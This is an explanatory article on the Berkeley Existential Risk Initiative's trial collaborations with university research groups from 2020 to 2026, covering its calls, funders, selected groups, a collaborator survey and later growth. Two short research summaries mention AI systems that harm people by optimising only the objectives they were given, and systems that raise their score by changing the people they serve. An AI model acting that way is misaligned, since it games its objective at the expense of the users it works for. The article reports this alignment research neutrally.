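# BERI's trial collaborations with university research groups, 2020–2021

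## Why BERI opened its services to new groups, and what it offered

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that gives free practical help to university researchers who work on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. It buys equipment for them, hires people to work with them and pays for their travel. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017. In its first three years, its university work centred on three groups: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In May 2020, and again in April 2021, BERI invited other university groups and individual academics to apply for the same kind of help. It took on several as trial collaborations, which could become continuing ones.

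### Why a funded research group might need BERI

A university research group can have money and still find it hard to spend. If it needs a web developer for a month, or someone to run a workshop, it has to go through hiring and purchasing offices built for other things. Open Philanthropy, a large US funder, described an early version of this problem in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, its write-up of a $403,890 grant it recommended in July 2017 for BERI's work with CHAI. It had the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend flexibly on technical, administrative and other support services, and at the time it valued BERI for supplying them to CHAI.

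BERI had already done web development and event coordination for CHAI, and it was considering hiring research engineers, software developers or research illustrators next. The grant was for contractors and part-time employees who would do this sort of work, and for the BERI core staff who would find them and deal with CHAI.

Open Philanthropy had funded the university directly, with a grant to UC Berkeley to launch CHAI, but when it later wanted the center to have machine learning engineers, it sent the money to BERI instead. It recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire them, temporarily or permanently, after conversations with professors and students persuaded it that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. Because Open Philanthropy had funded CHAI's work both ways, its choice of BERI is reasonably good evidence that the route matters. But it based that choice on an impression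 and some conversations. It published no comparison of how long a hire took with and without BERI, and BERI's staff reviewed both write-ups before publication.

If the trouble lies in how universities handle money, researchers at other universities probably have it too. Open Philanthropy drew the same inference in 2017, when it thought it plausible that BERI could later give similar help to other academic institutions and mentioned possible future "clients" besides CHAI. BERI acted on the idea publicly nearly three years later, with its 2020 call. By then it had already expanded beyond CHAI, its first client, through its work at Oxford and Cambridge.

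On a later version of its home page, BERI gave a further reason for working with many groups at once. It described a network of think tanks, charities, researchers and donors concerned with existential risk, and hoped to find and solve problems that several of them share. For example, someone who has worked out how to employ a contractor for one laboratory has less to work out for the second. The argument is sensible enough, though it applies better to problems that recur than to one university's particular rules.

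### From grantmaking to university support

At first, BERI both supported university groups and made grants, and it was a fairly large grantmaker for its field. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the announcement of its grants programme to September 2017, with $100,000 each for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does technical research on AI risk, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk more broadly. That December, the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn gave the programme about $5 million. In January 2018, BERI granted $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, to help it buy a permanent venue.

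BERI was still making grants in 2019. Between December 2018 and November 2019 it gave away about $1.6 million, including a single grant of $600,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. BERI put its total support for university groups from 2017 to May 2020 at "over $1 million". That figure is a lower bound, so the comparison is loose, but grants were probably the larger part of BERI's spending for a time.

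In August 2019 BERI announced that it would give up much of this by handing its part in grants to charitable organisations from Jaan Tallinn's donations over to one or more separate teams (quoted in Griffes, 2019, *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*). Critch would oversee the hand-off and would probably go on advising Tallinn independently. Within weeks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a new grantmaking body that began with advisers from BERI's team, was running some of these grants.

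The announcement covered only grants to organisations, so it would be too strong to say that BERI stopped making grants in 2019. BERI said it would continue to administer individual grants tied to its collaborations, and it left open whether it would seek Tallinn's money for another open competition for individuals like the one it had held in autumn 2018. Still, by the end of 2020 it was working almost entirely on support for researchers at universities and similar institutions. The passage that Griffes quoted does not mention taking on new university groups, so any link between the hand-off and the call nine months later is inferred from the order of events. The inference seems natural, because BERI would have had to decide what to do with its smaller activity after giving up the larger one.

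BERI had outside money for the expansion before it issued the call. Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant to BERI for general support and said it intended the money to help BERI establish new collaborations. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a notice of the same grant, dates the award to January 2020. General support is unrestricted, so BERI was not required to spend the money on new collaborations. The grant was about a twentieth of the approximately $3.1 million BERI spent in 2020. It could not have funded a large programme by itself, but it would have paid for some staff time and a first round of purchases.

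BERI's leadership changed at about the same time. Sawyer Bernath has run BERI since 2020, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The entry's source is a notice of board and staff changes that BERI published in February 2020, three months before it opened its services to new groups.

### The calls of May 2020 and April 2021

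Bernath, posting as sawyer (2020), first announced in *BERI seeking new collaborators* that BERI was expanding its free services to "a wider set of university-affiliated groups and projects". BERI published a second call almost a year later, in April 2021. The two calls share much of their wording and differ mostly in how much detail BERI gave.

| | May 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | University-affiliated groups and individual researchers | The same |
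| What work qualified | "Long-termist projects" | The same |
| What BERI promised | Free services, with no examples in the text | Free services, such as buying equipment, food and software, maintaining an Uber account and hiring experts |
| Deadline | None | 20 June |
| Past support, by BERI's count | Over $1 million, at UC Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge | Over $2 million, at the same three universities "and elsewhere" |
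| COVID-19 | An offer to help people try new ways of working | No mention |

"Long-termist" (now usually one word) describes work mainly concerned with how present actions affect the long-term future. This was a broad entry requirement, since BERI named no discipline or particular risk. Its stated mission, to improve civilization's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing, narrowed the requirement only a little. A machine learning laboratory or a lone political scientist could apply, provided they had a university connection and a plausible link to the long term.

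The 2021 deadline may have changed how BERI chose groups. A deadline lets a charity compare applications with each other instead of judging each one on its own as it arrives. In 2021 BERI referred to "winning applicants", a phrase that was not in the first call, but the phrase alone is weak evidence that it ranked them.

BERI put its total support at "over $1 million" in May 2020 and "over $2 million" in April 2021. Both figures are minimums, so they don't establish how much it provided in the year between. If the actual totals were $1.9 million and $2.1 million, the year's support was $200,000, but it could also have been well over $1 million. The figures show only that the total had passed $2 million by the spring of 2021 and that some of the support had by then gone beyond the three original universities. BERI described the money as administrative and operational support, which differs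 from the grants it had been making to organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The first call mentioned the pandemic only briefly. Bernath wrote that, "particularly in light of COVID-19," BERI was ready to help people try out new ways of getting things done. He gave no examples, but this help might have included equipment for working at home or moving a workshop online, either of which a small charity could presumably arrange faster than a university in the spring of 2020. The pandemic may have made the offer timely, but it can hardly have been the reason for the expansion, since the grant for new collaborations dates from January, before American campuses closed.

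Neither announcement described the support as a trial, although the collaborations that followed were trials. A researcher who read only the 2020 call would have expected to become a collaborator without a provisional stage. By 2023, BERI was using the word "trial" in the title of a call, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*.

### The terms of support

The services were free to the group because donors paid for them. The donor list in BERI's *Transparency* includes only those who agreed to be named, but the main sources of funding are public. According to the EA Forum entry, by July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and around $5 million from others. These totals cover BERI's whole history and include money it passed on as grants, so they do not measure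 the cost of the new collaborations.

Applicants did not have to identify with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and the source of much of the interest in existential risk. BERI had close ties to the movement. It had shared an office for a year with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, and several BERI employees considered themselves members. But BERI's executive director preferred not to apply the label to the organisation, fearing that researchers who did not use it themselves would be less likely to get in touch. Advertising on the EA Forum was somewhat at odds with this concern, since most of the forum's readers did use the label. Both calls asked readers to pass the news on, which would have helped a little in reaching other researchers.

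Successful applicants received operational support from BERI, which let a laboratory benefit from a donation without the money having to enter a university account. If a donor gives $20,000 to a laboratory directly, the university receives the money and becomes the buyer or employer for whatever the laboratory wants, so its purchasing and personnel rules apply. With operational support, the donor gives the money to BERI, which buys a laptop or employs a programmer for the laboratory.

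In a hypothetical hire, a professor needs a programmer for ten weeks to rebuild the code behind an experiment. The details are invented and do not describe BERI's own procedure.

1. The professor writes to BERI with a description of the job and a likely cost.
2. BERI checks that the job serves the group's research. It has already vetted the group's mission against its own, so it does not have to judge the whole research programme again.
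3. BERI advertises the job, or approaches someone the professor has suggested, and signs a contract with the programmer.
4. The programmer works with the professor's group and takes direction from it on the research.
5. The programmer sends the invoices to BERI, and BERI pays them from its own funds.

A software licence would take fewer steps: a request, a check and a payment. The engineers for CHAI are a real example of the same arrangement on a larger scale. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000, and Berkeley received the engineers' work.

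The most obvious benefit is speed. BERI has described its aim as helping groups do things that are "difficult or impossible" through university administration, and when hiring a programmer that way is impossible, without BERI the group would have no programmer. A donor also benefits, because BERI sees each thing it pays for and can decline a request that has drifted away from existential risk, whereas a university might spend an unrestricted grant on almost anything. The drawback is that the laboratory depends on BERI, which matters more when the support is provisional. It would keep a $20,000 grant whatever happened to the donor, but it would lose a programmer on BERI's payroll if BERI stopped paying.

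In practice, BERI's services and grants overlapped. BERI continued to administer some individual grants within its collaborations, and it has described itself as a source of "flexible funding" as well as services. Teesside University, in England, lists a research project called the *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund*, which also appears to have been a sum of money. Its purpose was to explore research on existential risks from AI.

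The Teesside project ran from 13 January to 17 December 2021, about eleven months. This should not be taken as the standard length of a trial, because Teesside did not label the project a trial and it began before the second call went out. In both announcements, BERI set no length for its support and no limit on what it would spend on a group. The only selection criteria it gave were a university affiliation and longtermist work. BERI did not say in the 2021 call how many people had answered the first one, so readers cannot tell from the announcements how competitive the 2020 selection was.

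## The groups selected and the trials that became ongoing

BERI took on six groups as trial collaborations in 2020 and planned to add more in 2021. By December 2021 it had fifteen university collaborations, ten of which were still trials. The other five were its main collaborations. Three of these were the original groups, and the other two, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had begun as trials in 2020.

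| Group | University | Field | Status, December 2021 | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | UC Berkeley | Technical AI safety | Main | Before 2020 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | Existential risk in general | Main | Before 2020 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge | Existential risk in general | Main | Before 2020 |
| SERI | Stanford | Existential risk, with programmes for students | Main, formerly trial | 2020 |
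| Autonomous Learning Laboratory | UMass Amherst | Reinforcement learning | Main, formerly trial | 2020 |
| InterACT | UC Berkeley | AI and robots that work with people | Trial | 2020 |
| Meir Friedenberg and Joe Halpern | Cornell | Formal theory of blame | Trial | 2020 |
| Yale Effective Altruism | Yale | Discussion groups on existential risk | Trial | 2020 |
| Tech Policy Lab | Cornell | Technology policy | Trial | 2020 or 2021 |
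| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) | UC Berkeley | Digital security | Trial | 2021 |
| David Krueger's lab | Cambridge | Deep learning and AI alignment | Trial | 2021 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell's lab | MIT | AI alignment | Trial | 2021 |
| Sculpting Evolution | MIT Media Lab | Genetic engineering and biosecurity | Trial | 2021 |
| The Anh Han's group | Teesside | Game theory of AI development | Trial | 2021 |
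| Safe Robotics Laboratory | Princeton | Robot safety | Trial | 2021 |

BERI counted only 14 university collaborations when it surveyed its collaborators in January 2022. It did not name them, so it is unclear which of the 15 is missing. A trial may have ended over the new year, or BERI may not have counted Yale Effective Altruism, a student club, as a university collaboration.

### Who joined, and when

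Of the six trials from 2020, two had become main collaborations a year later and three were still trials. The sixth was with Baobao Zhang and Sarah Kreps, political scientists at Cornell. By December 2021 BERI no longer listed it under their names, but it did list Cornell's Tech Policy Lab, which Kreps directed, so the collaboration had probably continued under the lab's name. Zhang left for Syracuse University in 2021, which would explain the change. If the collaboration did continue, all six trials lasted through their first year in some form. That's a good rate, but a year is not long, and a charity that wants more collaborators has little reason to end a cheap trial early.

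BERI added the remaining six trials in 2021. At least one probably didn't come from the April call, because BERI's project at Teesside University had already begun by then. The project was presumably Han's, since he works there. He may have answered the 2020 call, which had no deadline, or BERI may have found him without a call.

Several of the trial groups already had some connection to BERI or to Berkeley. CLTC is part of the university. Anca Dragan, who leads InterACT, is a Berkeley professor with a role in CHAI. Hadfield-Menell and Jaime Fernández Fisac, who runs the Princeton laboratory, both earned their doctorates at Berkeley. Krueger had written a research agenda on existential risk from AI with Andrew Critch, BERI's founder. These connections don't mean that the five groups skipped the application, but the groups could easily have heard of BERI without a public announcement. The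 calls may therefore have brought in fewer groups from outside BERI's existing network than a reader would assume from the list of universities.

### What the trial groups worked on

Most of the ten trials were about AI, although BERI had asked only for longtermist work. InterACT develops AI agents that can work with and around people. A robot handing someone a cup, for instance, has to predict where the person's hand will go and guess whether they want the cup. The Princeton laboratory looks for ways to keep robots out of dangerous situations even when people nearby act unexpectedly.

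Hadfield-Menell's lab works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. He and Simon Zhuang had modelled one way this goes wrong. In their model, a person cares about several things but describes only some of them to a machine, and all of them draw on the same limited resources. The machine does best on the things it was told about by taking resources away from the others, which can leave the person worse off even though the machine did what they asked.

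Krueger's lab studies alignment in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Some of his earlier work was on systems that can improve their score by changing the people they serve, as a news feed might by making its readers' tastes more predictable. Han, at Teesside, uses evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread through a population, to work out when competing AI developers will cut corners on safety. Halpern, a computer scientist, and his doctoral student Friedenberg had proposed a mathematical definition of how much blame each member of a group deserves for something they caused together.

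The other four trials were more varied. CLTC studies how digital security may change over the coming years, and its work includes AI policy. The Tech Policy Lab studies the politics and regulation of new technologies. Kevin Esvelt's Sculpting Evolution group works on genetically engineering wild populations and protecting against engineered pandemics. At Yale Effective Altruism, which had no laboratory, BERI supported discussion groups on existential risk.

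### The Stanford conversion

SERI brings together Stanford faculty and students who work on existential risk. It runs a summer research fellowship for students. Programmes like this suit BERI well because they involve many small payments to people who are not university staff.

In the first half of 2021, BERI received three grants for SERI, totaling $603,000. The largest was $333,000 from Jaan Tallinn, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round of that year. Longterm Wiki's grants database entry, *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*, lists BERI as the recipient charity. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for longtermist projects, reported a $60,000 grant for general-purpose support of SERI "via" BERI in *May 2021* (2021). Open Philanthropy recommended the remaining $210,000 for stipends in the summer fellowship, and Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative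 — SERI Summer Fellowship* dates that award to May.

Open Philanthropy had also supported SERI in January 2021. It listed that support separately from its support for BERI, so the money probably did not go through BERI. Funders could evidently pay for work at Stanford without BERI, but they chose to use it for some purposes, as Open Philanthropy had done with CHAI.

The $603,000 was a lot of money for a trial collaboration. BERI spent about $2.3 million in 2021, so the three grants equalled roughly a quarter of its spending, though it may not have spent them all that year. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* describes a comparable grant of $705,000 to BERI for its work with CHAI, one of the original three groups, but that grant covered two years and included the salaries of machine learning researchers.

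The three grants were not independent endorsements. Tallinn was BERI's largest donor and Open Philanthropy its second largest. The chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, Asya Bergal, worked at Open Philanthropy, and the fund had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for between $1 million and $1.5 million. These people read each other's assessments and moved in the same circles, though each had other things to spend the money on.

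SERI became a main collaboration sometime between December 2020 and December 2021. BERI did not explain in its calls how a trial could become permanent, but the most likely reason for the change is the money. Of the $603,000, $393,000 was for general support, which SERI could draw on as needs came up, and it would have been strange for BERI to hold that much for a group while still deciding whether to work with it. But BERI could have committed to SERI before the funders did.

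Open Philanthropy gave further support in November 2021, which the $603,000 does not include. In April 2022 it recommended three grants to BERI, totalling $1,008,127, for a new SERI programme called MATS (Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars). According to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)*, these paid for the programme's second cohort. MATS offered its scholars talks, workshops and a research mentor, and introduced them to alignment researchers in Berkeley. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* (2026) lists another $400,000 for that summer's fellowships, nearly twice the 2021 figure. In total, BERI received at least $1.4 million for SERI in 2022, more than double the three grants from the first half of 2021.

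### The Massachusetts conversion

Much less is known about how the Autonomous Learning Laboratory became a main collaboration. The laboratory, led by Philip Thomas, studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It is a machine learning laboratory, as CHAI largely is, so it would also have had use for computing equipment, software and programmers.

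In his best-known work, Thomas and his colleagues designed learning algorithms that let a user define unacceptable behaviour and set a maximum probability for it, such as 5%. The algorithm sets aside part of its data to test a solution, and returns the solution only if the test gives enough statistical confidence that it will stay within the limit. Otherwise, it reports that it found none. A hospital could use such a method to adjust insulin doses without accepting a program that causes more episodes of low blood sugar. The work is not directly about existential risk, but it is relevant to BERI's mission because a method for ruling out bad behaviour could matter more as AI systems become more capable.

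No large grant to BERI for this laboratory is known from 2021. If there was none, BERI did not require a trial group to bring its own donors before making the relationship permanent. BERI could pay for modest support from its general funds, which may have been all the laboratory needed.

### Grants for CHAI, Krueger and AI standards

BERI also continued to receive money for its older collaborators. In the same round as the SERI grant, the Long-Term Future Fund gave BERI $48,000 to fund two research engineers at CHAI, Cody Wild and Steven Wang. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the assessment, thought it would be a waste for CHAI's alignment researchers to spend much of their time on ordinary engineering. He also thought a bad engineer can be worse than none, because messy code in a shared codebase slows everyone else down. He was less worried about this with Wild and Wang because they would work mostly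 on their own and had already done the same job at CHAI. Adam Gleave, a CHAI researcher and fund manager who did not vote on the grant, spoke well of their work.

The fund's grant to Krueger in that round was larger, up to $200,000, but it probably did not pass through BERI. The fund named BERI in connection with SERI and CHAI but not Krueger. Krueger was also not among BERI's 2020 trials, so he may not yet have been a collaborator on 2 April 2021, the date the fund gave for its payout.

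Krueger wanted the money for doctoral students and computing. His department had only about two graphics processors per student, and many funding deadlines for new students had passed before Cambridge offered him the job. Gleave, who assessed this grant, favoured leaving the money unrestricted so that Krueger could make quick offers to students with other options. BERI could have bought the processors, but it cannot admit doctoral students, so a grant straight to the laboratory made more sense for funding them.

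Krueger's group had other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it about $1 million in 2021, and the Long-Term Future Fund expected to recover up to $120,000 of its own grant from that money. The only grant known to have reached BERI for Krueger was much smaller. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — David Krueger Collaboration* records $40,000 in April 2022. BERI seems to have supplemented his other funding by helping with purchases and short jobs, while other donors paid for the laboratory itself.

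In July 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Standards*, BERI received $300,000 for work on safety standards for advanced AI, and CLTC was to receive a separate grant for related work. It seems likely that the standards work was at least part of BERI's trial with CLTC, since both organisations were working on the subject by the time BERI listed CLTC as a trial. But Open Philanthropy did not describe the $300,000 as support for a collaboration with CLTC, and its decision to pay the center separately means that some of the work did not depend on BERI.

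### The ten trials after 2021

Only two of the ten trials left clear evidence that they continued into 2022 or later.

| Trial in December 2021 | Later evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| InterACT | Grant to BERI for the lab, January 2025 | Documented: continued |
| Krueger's lab | Grant to BERI for the collaboration, April 2022 | Documented to April 2022, then unknown |
| CLTC | A job in AI standards linked to BERI, with no mention of CLTC | Unknown |
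| Hadfield-Menell's lab | BERI named MIT, but no group there | Unknown |
| Sculpting Evolution | BERI named MIT, but no group there | Unknown |
| Han's group | Project fund closed in December 2021 | Unknown |
| Tech Policy Lab | None | Unknown |
| Friedenberg and Halpern | None | Unknown |
| Safe Robotics Laboratory | None | Unknown |
| Yale Effective Altruism | None | Unknown |

InterACT is the best example of a trial that became ongoing. The trial began in 2020, and in January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $59,400 to BERI to support the lab. Around the same time, Open Philanthropy was also supporting the lab's work through a gift to UC Berkeley. The collaboration had lasted more than four years by then, so it was no longer really a trial, but it is unknown whether BERI ever formally made InterACT a main collaborator.

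The April 2022 grant shows that BERI's collaboration with Krueger continued past its first year. He later moved from Cambridge to the University of Montreal, so any collaboration with him after that would have been with a different laboratory.

The evidence for MIT is suggestive. *BERI is seeking new collaborators (2022)* (sawyer, 2022) listed Stanford and MIT, neither of which appeared in the previous year's call, among the places where BERI had supported groups. BERI's only known collaborators at MIT were Hadfield-Menell's lab and Sculpting Evolution, so at least one of them had probably received real help by May 2022. *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* mentions MIT again in July 2023, but this doesn't show that either group was still working with BERI, because a total of past support would include groups that had left.

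The end of the Teesside project closed one fund, but BERI still listed Han's group among its trials that month and could have kept buying things for the group. Between July 2022 and July 2023, someone added a notice for an AI standards research assistant to BERI's topic page on the EA Forum, so the standards work had probably continued, whether or not CLTC was still involved.

The other four groups may have stayed with BERI for years without a grant of their own. BERI would have paid for a few laptops or a room for a discussion group from its general budget, and no funder would have had reason to announce them. The absence of a grant is therefore much weaker evidence that a collaboration ended than a grant is that it continued.

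## What the support achieved and how the programme grew

The length of a collaboration is only a rough guide to whether BERI's support was useful, because a group could stay with BERI for years without benefiting much. In January 2022, BERI asked its collaborators directly whether the support had helped.

### The January 2022 survey

BERI sent its survey to 58 people in 14 university collaborations and received 28 anonymous replies. On average, respondents said that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would probably not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own time and effort. BERI apparently made no useful difference to the remaining 11% or so. Respondents also said that BERI's involvement had made 1% of their projects slower or more difficult.

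The 1% comes from a single person who had trouble with it. Only 23 people answered that question. Of these, 22 put the share at zero and one put it at 20%, which averages to about 0.9%.

The true share may well have been lower than 35%, because about half of the people BERI asked did not reply, and those who had found BERI most useful were probably the most willing to fill in its form. If BERI had made no project possible for the 30 who did not reply, the average across all 58 would be about 17%. That assumption is pessimistic, and 17% would still be a respectable result. If the 35% is right, it is impressive for a charity that one person was running at the time.

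BERI also chose whom to ask. During 2021, it had helped 47 of the 58 people, and it picked the other 11 because they had worked with it especially closely before then. Favouring recent projects makes some sense because people remember them better, but a researcher who tried BERI once in 2019 and gave up on it was unlikely to be asked.

The averages count each respondent equally, however many projects they had. Suppose one researcher had ten projects with BERI's help, one of which depended on it, and another had a single project, which also depended on it. Their answers would be 10% and 100%, which average 55%, although only two of the eleven projects (18%) needed BERI. With different numbers, the average could just as easily be too low. BERI acknowledged the problem in a footnote but did not publish the number of projects behind each answer, so nobody else can correct for it.

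The question was also hard to answer. To say that a project would not have happened without BERI, researchers had to guess what their university would have allowed and whether they would have found another way to do it, as motivated people often do. They were also judging a free service that they presumably wanted to keep, although anonymity would have reduced the pressure to be polite. A "project" could have been anything from a software purchase to a summer fellowship, so even an accurate percentage would not measure how much valuable research BERI made possible.

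The survey is even weaker evidence about the trial collaborations, because BERI did not report their answers separately. BERI asked an average of about four people per collaboration, but some trials had very few researchers (the one with Friedenberg and Halpern at Cornell had two). The large, older centres at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge probably supplied most of the replies. A new group with less practice at using BERI might have got less from it, or more if it had no administrators of its own.

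The written comments show more clearly what people valued. BERI published ten on what respondents liked and four on what they disliked, and left out one it could not anonymise. Most of the praise was for BERI's speed and how little work its help required of the researchers. One person described help with "processes that are otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". Another doubted that they could have set up their organisation without BERI. In half of the favourable comments, respondents singled out their contact at BERI, who must often have been its director, Sawyer Bernath.

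Two of the four critical comments contained little criticism. One respondent couldn't think of anything, and another wished there were more of BERI. A third respondent found BERI's advice good about 90% of the time and regretted not following their own intuition on some occasions. The most substantial complaint came from someone who stopped qualifying for BERI's operational support when they left an organisation it supported. They had to move their operations elsewhere, and would have liked BERI to keep them on or at least help for longer. This is a weakness of tying help to a group, because academics move often, as Zhang and Krueger both did.

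That summer, BERI summed up the survey as "people like BERI", which is a fair reading of the comments and easier to defend than the 35% figure.

### An outside donor's view

The fullest outside assessment came from a donor who had reviewed AI safety organisations every year since 2016 to help others decide where to give. In the 2020 and 2021 reviews, this donor thought BERI was "potentially" attractive because it offered a more targeted way to help than giving to universities directly. University groups connect work on existential risk to mainstream academia, but donors have little control over how their money is used, because the groups must work within university rules and their academics can largely follow their own interests.

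BERI did not direct the research either. According to the 2021 review, it worked on a "pull model", in which groups asked for what they needed and BERI was unlikely to refuse a legal request. It used its judgement in choosing a group, then mostly trusted the group to know what would help. BERI's power to decline a purchase is a weak safeguard if it is rarely used. A donor who disliked BERI's choice of groups would therefore have had little reason to give to it.

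Donors could earmark a gift for one collaboration, but the reviewer guessed that this would make almost no difference for a small donor. If someone gave $500 for the Stanford group, BERI could spend $500 less of its unrestricted money there and $500 more at Cambridge. Another donor was more favourable to BERI, arguing that a direct gift to one of the large centres might only replace money from the university or other donors, or come with limits on how the centre could spend it. Both arguments may be right, since BERI can add to a group's resources even when a small donor cannot choose which group benefits.

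The reviewer published each year's final verdict in rot13, a simple cipher, so that readers could make up their own minds first. In 2020 the reviewer called BERI "very promising", thought it could significantly boost academic research while keeping it focused on the mission, and said they would probably donate. The only stated concern was that BERI was "something of a one-man operation". The reviewer had known its founder, Andrew Critch, well, but knew very little about Bernath. In 2021 the reviewer gave to the Long-Term Future Fund and said that BERI would probably have been their second choice.

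These verdicts are evidence that BERI's plan persuaded a careful outsider, but only weak evidence that it worked. The reviewer judged most organisations by their published research, which BERI does not produce. BERI was also relaxed about credit, so some researchers it helped would not have thanked it in their papers. In 2021 the reviewer declared many conflicts of interest, which could have involved any of the organisations under review, and asked readers not to treat the choice as a recommendation.

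BERI's spending fell from $3.5 million in 2019 to $2.3 million in 2021, with about $2 million planned for 2022. In December 2020 the reviewer put that year's spending at $3.12 million, but a year later gave it as $2.8 million. The later figure is probably better, since the year was over by then. BERI had been giving up its grantmaking over the same period, so the decline does not show that it was cutting back its help to universities. In December 2020 and again in December 2021, it had about $2.4 million in cash and pledges, enough for roughly a year.

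### From 15 groups to 37

BERI invited applications again in May 2022, with a deadline of 26 June, and kept the previous year's terms. It said its support for university groups since 2017 totalled over $4 million. BERI (2022) also pointed applicants to the survey results, which included complaints.

By mid-July, BERI was working with 22 research groups, up from 15 in December. The deadline for the call had passed only three weeks earlier, so unless BERI chose very quickly, some of the seven extra groups must have joined by another route, as the Teesside group probably had in the previous round.

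BERI was also trying to become less of a one-person charity. In *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director*, Bernath, posting as sawyer (2022), called the job BERI's first "core" hire in three years. The other people BERI had taken on in that time worked inside particular research groups and had no part in running BERI. The new deputy started in about April 2023.

BERI issued its next call in July 2023, with a deadline of 31 August. The terms were almost the same, but in *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* BERI asked for research that matched its mission and no longer used the word "longtermist". By then, its stated total had passed $6 million. In October, Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 for BERI to take on a larger group of collaborators for 2024.

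BERI (2024) counted 37 university groups in January 2024 and reported adding twice as many groups in 2023 as in any earlier year. If BERI added at least seven groups in 2022, it must have added at least 14 in 2023, which would account for nearly all of the rise from 22 to 37.

The funding BERI provided grew more slowly than the number of groups. Its stated total rose from over $2 million in April 2021 to over $4 million in May 2022 and over $6 million in July 2023. If BERI rounded down to the nearest million each time, it provided between $1 million and $3 million in each interval. These figures show no sharp increase, so the average group probably received less than before.

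The number of groups BERI supported is a poor guide to where its money or time went, because a small collaboration can cost very little. In September 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $30,000 over three years for BERI's support of Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, following an earlier grant that March. At $10,000 a year, the $70,000 for the 2024 intake would have covered seven such groups for a year. By contrast, Open Philanthropy recommended $713,000 to BERI in February 2024 for work on AI standards and on frameworks for managing AI risk, with a separate grant to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for related work.

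Staff time may have been scarcer than money. In October 2024, BERI's deputy director reported that she had spent 35% of her time over the past year directly supporting university collaborations, through tasks such as calls, hiring, purchases and payments. In a 40-hour week, that is 14 hours, or about 23 minutes per group if spread evenly over 37 groups, although the executive director would have helped some of them too. Many groups can get by on this if they only need an occasional purchase. About half of BERI's work was unplanned, including new requests from collaborators, so a few difficult requests in the same week could presumably have slowed support for everyone.

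### BERI in 2026

In April 2026, BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries, about three times its count of university groups in January 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because BERI now also acts as a fiscal sponsor, which is a legal and financial host for a project that is not itself a charity. A fiscal sponsor receives the project's donations, holds its money, signs its contracts and handles its tax and compliance. A sponsored project relies on BERI for its legal existence, whereas a laboratory at Princeton is already hosted by its university and uses BERI for extra help.

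BERI's home page that month gave the total number of groups and projects supported as "150+" in one place and as over 115 and over 105 in others. The smaller figures may be left over from earlier versions. If BERI had 115 active collaborations, the total it had ever supported must have been higher, since some had surely ended. That makes "150+" the most plausible of the three. None of these figures separates university groups from other projects, so it is unclear how far the original programme has grown since early 2024.

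The financial figures are just as hard to compare. BERI reported more than $8.26 million "in grants" for 2025 but did not say whether it had received or given out this money. It also reported over $33 million in programme spending since 2017, a much wider category than university support, which it had put at $6 million by July 2023.

Sponsorship could help people like the survey respondent who lost BERI's support on leaving an organisation, because a project can now belong to BERI without belonging to a university. BERI did not present sponsorship as a response to that complaint, and it can turn projects down. No open call for collaborators is known from 2025 or 2026. BERI's 2026 description of the deputy director's job includes evaluating promising new projects and partnerships, so groups may now join through individual conversations. It is also unclear whether all of BERI's help is still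 free, since fiscal sponsors usually keep a percentage of the money they handle.

BERI also continues to provide the older kind of support. In 2026 it was hiring a research assistant for Jaime Fernández Fisac's Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton, for 10 hours a week at $35–50 an hour. Pay for the first six months would total roughly $9,000 to $13,000, and any extension would depend on fundraising. The laboratory was one of ten trial collaborations in 2021. At least four of the ten (this laboratory, Hadfield-Menell's group, InterACT and Krueger's lab) had BERI's support in some later year, though it may not have been continuous.

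The worry about a one-man operation has partly eased. Elizabeth Cooper, the former deputy, is now executive director, and BERI was looking for a deputy who could run it alone within one to two years. BERI says the job covers what would be five or six roles at a larger organisation. It expected to hire several more people within a year.

BERI has published less about itself as it has grown. It released an annual report for each year from 2020 to 2023, but in July 2025 its transparency page listed none for 2024. In 2026 it published its first blog post in nearly two years.
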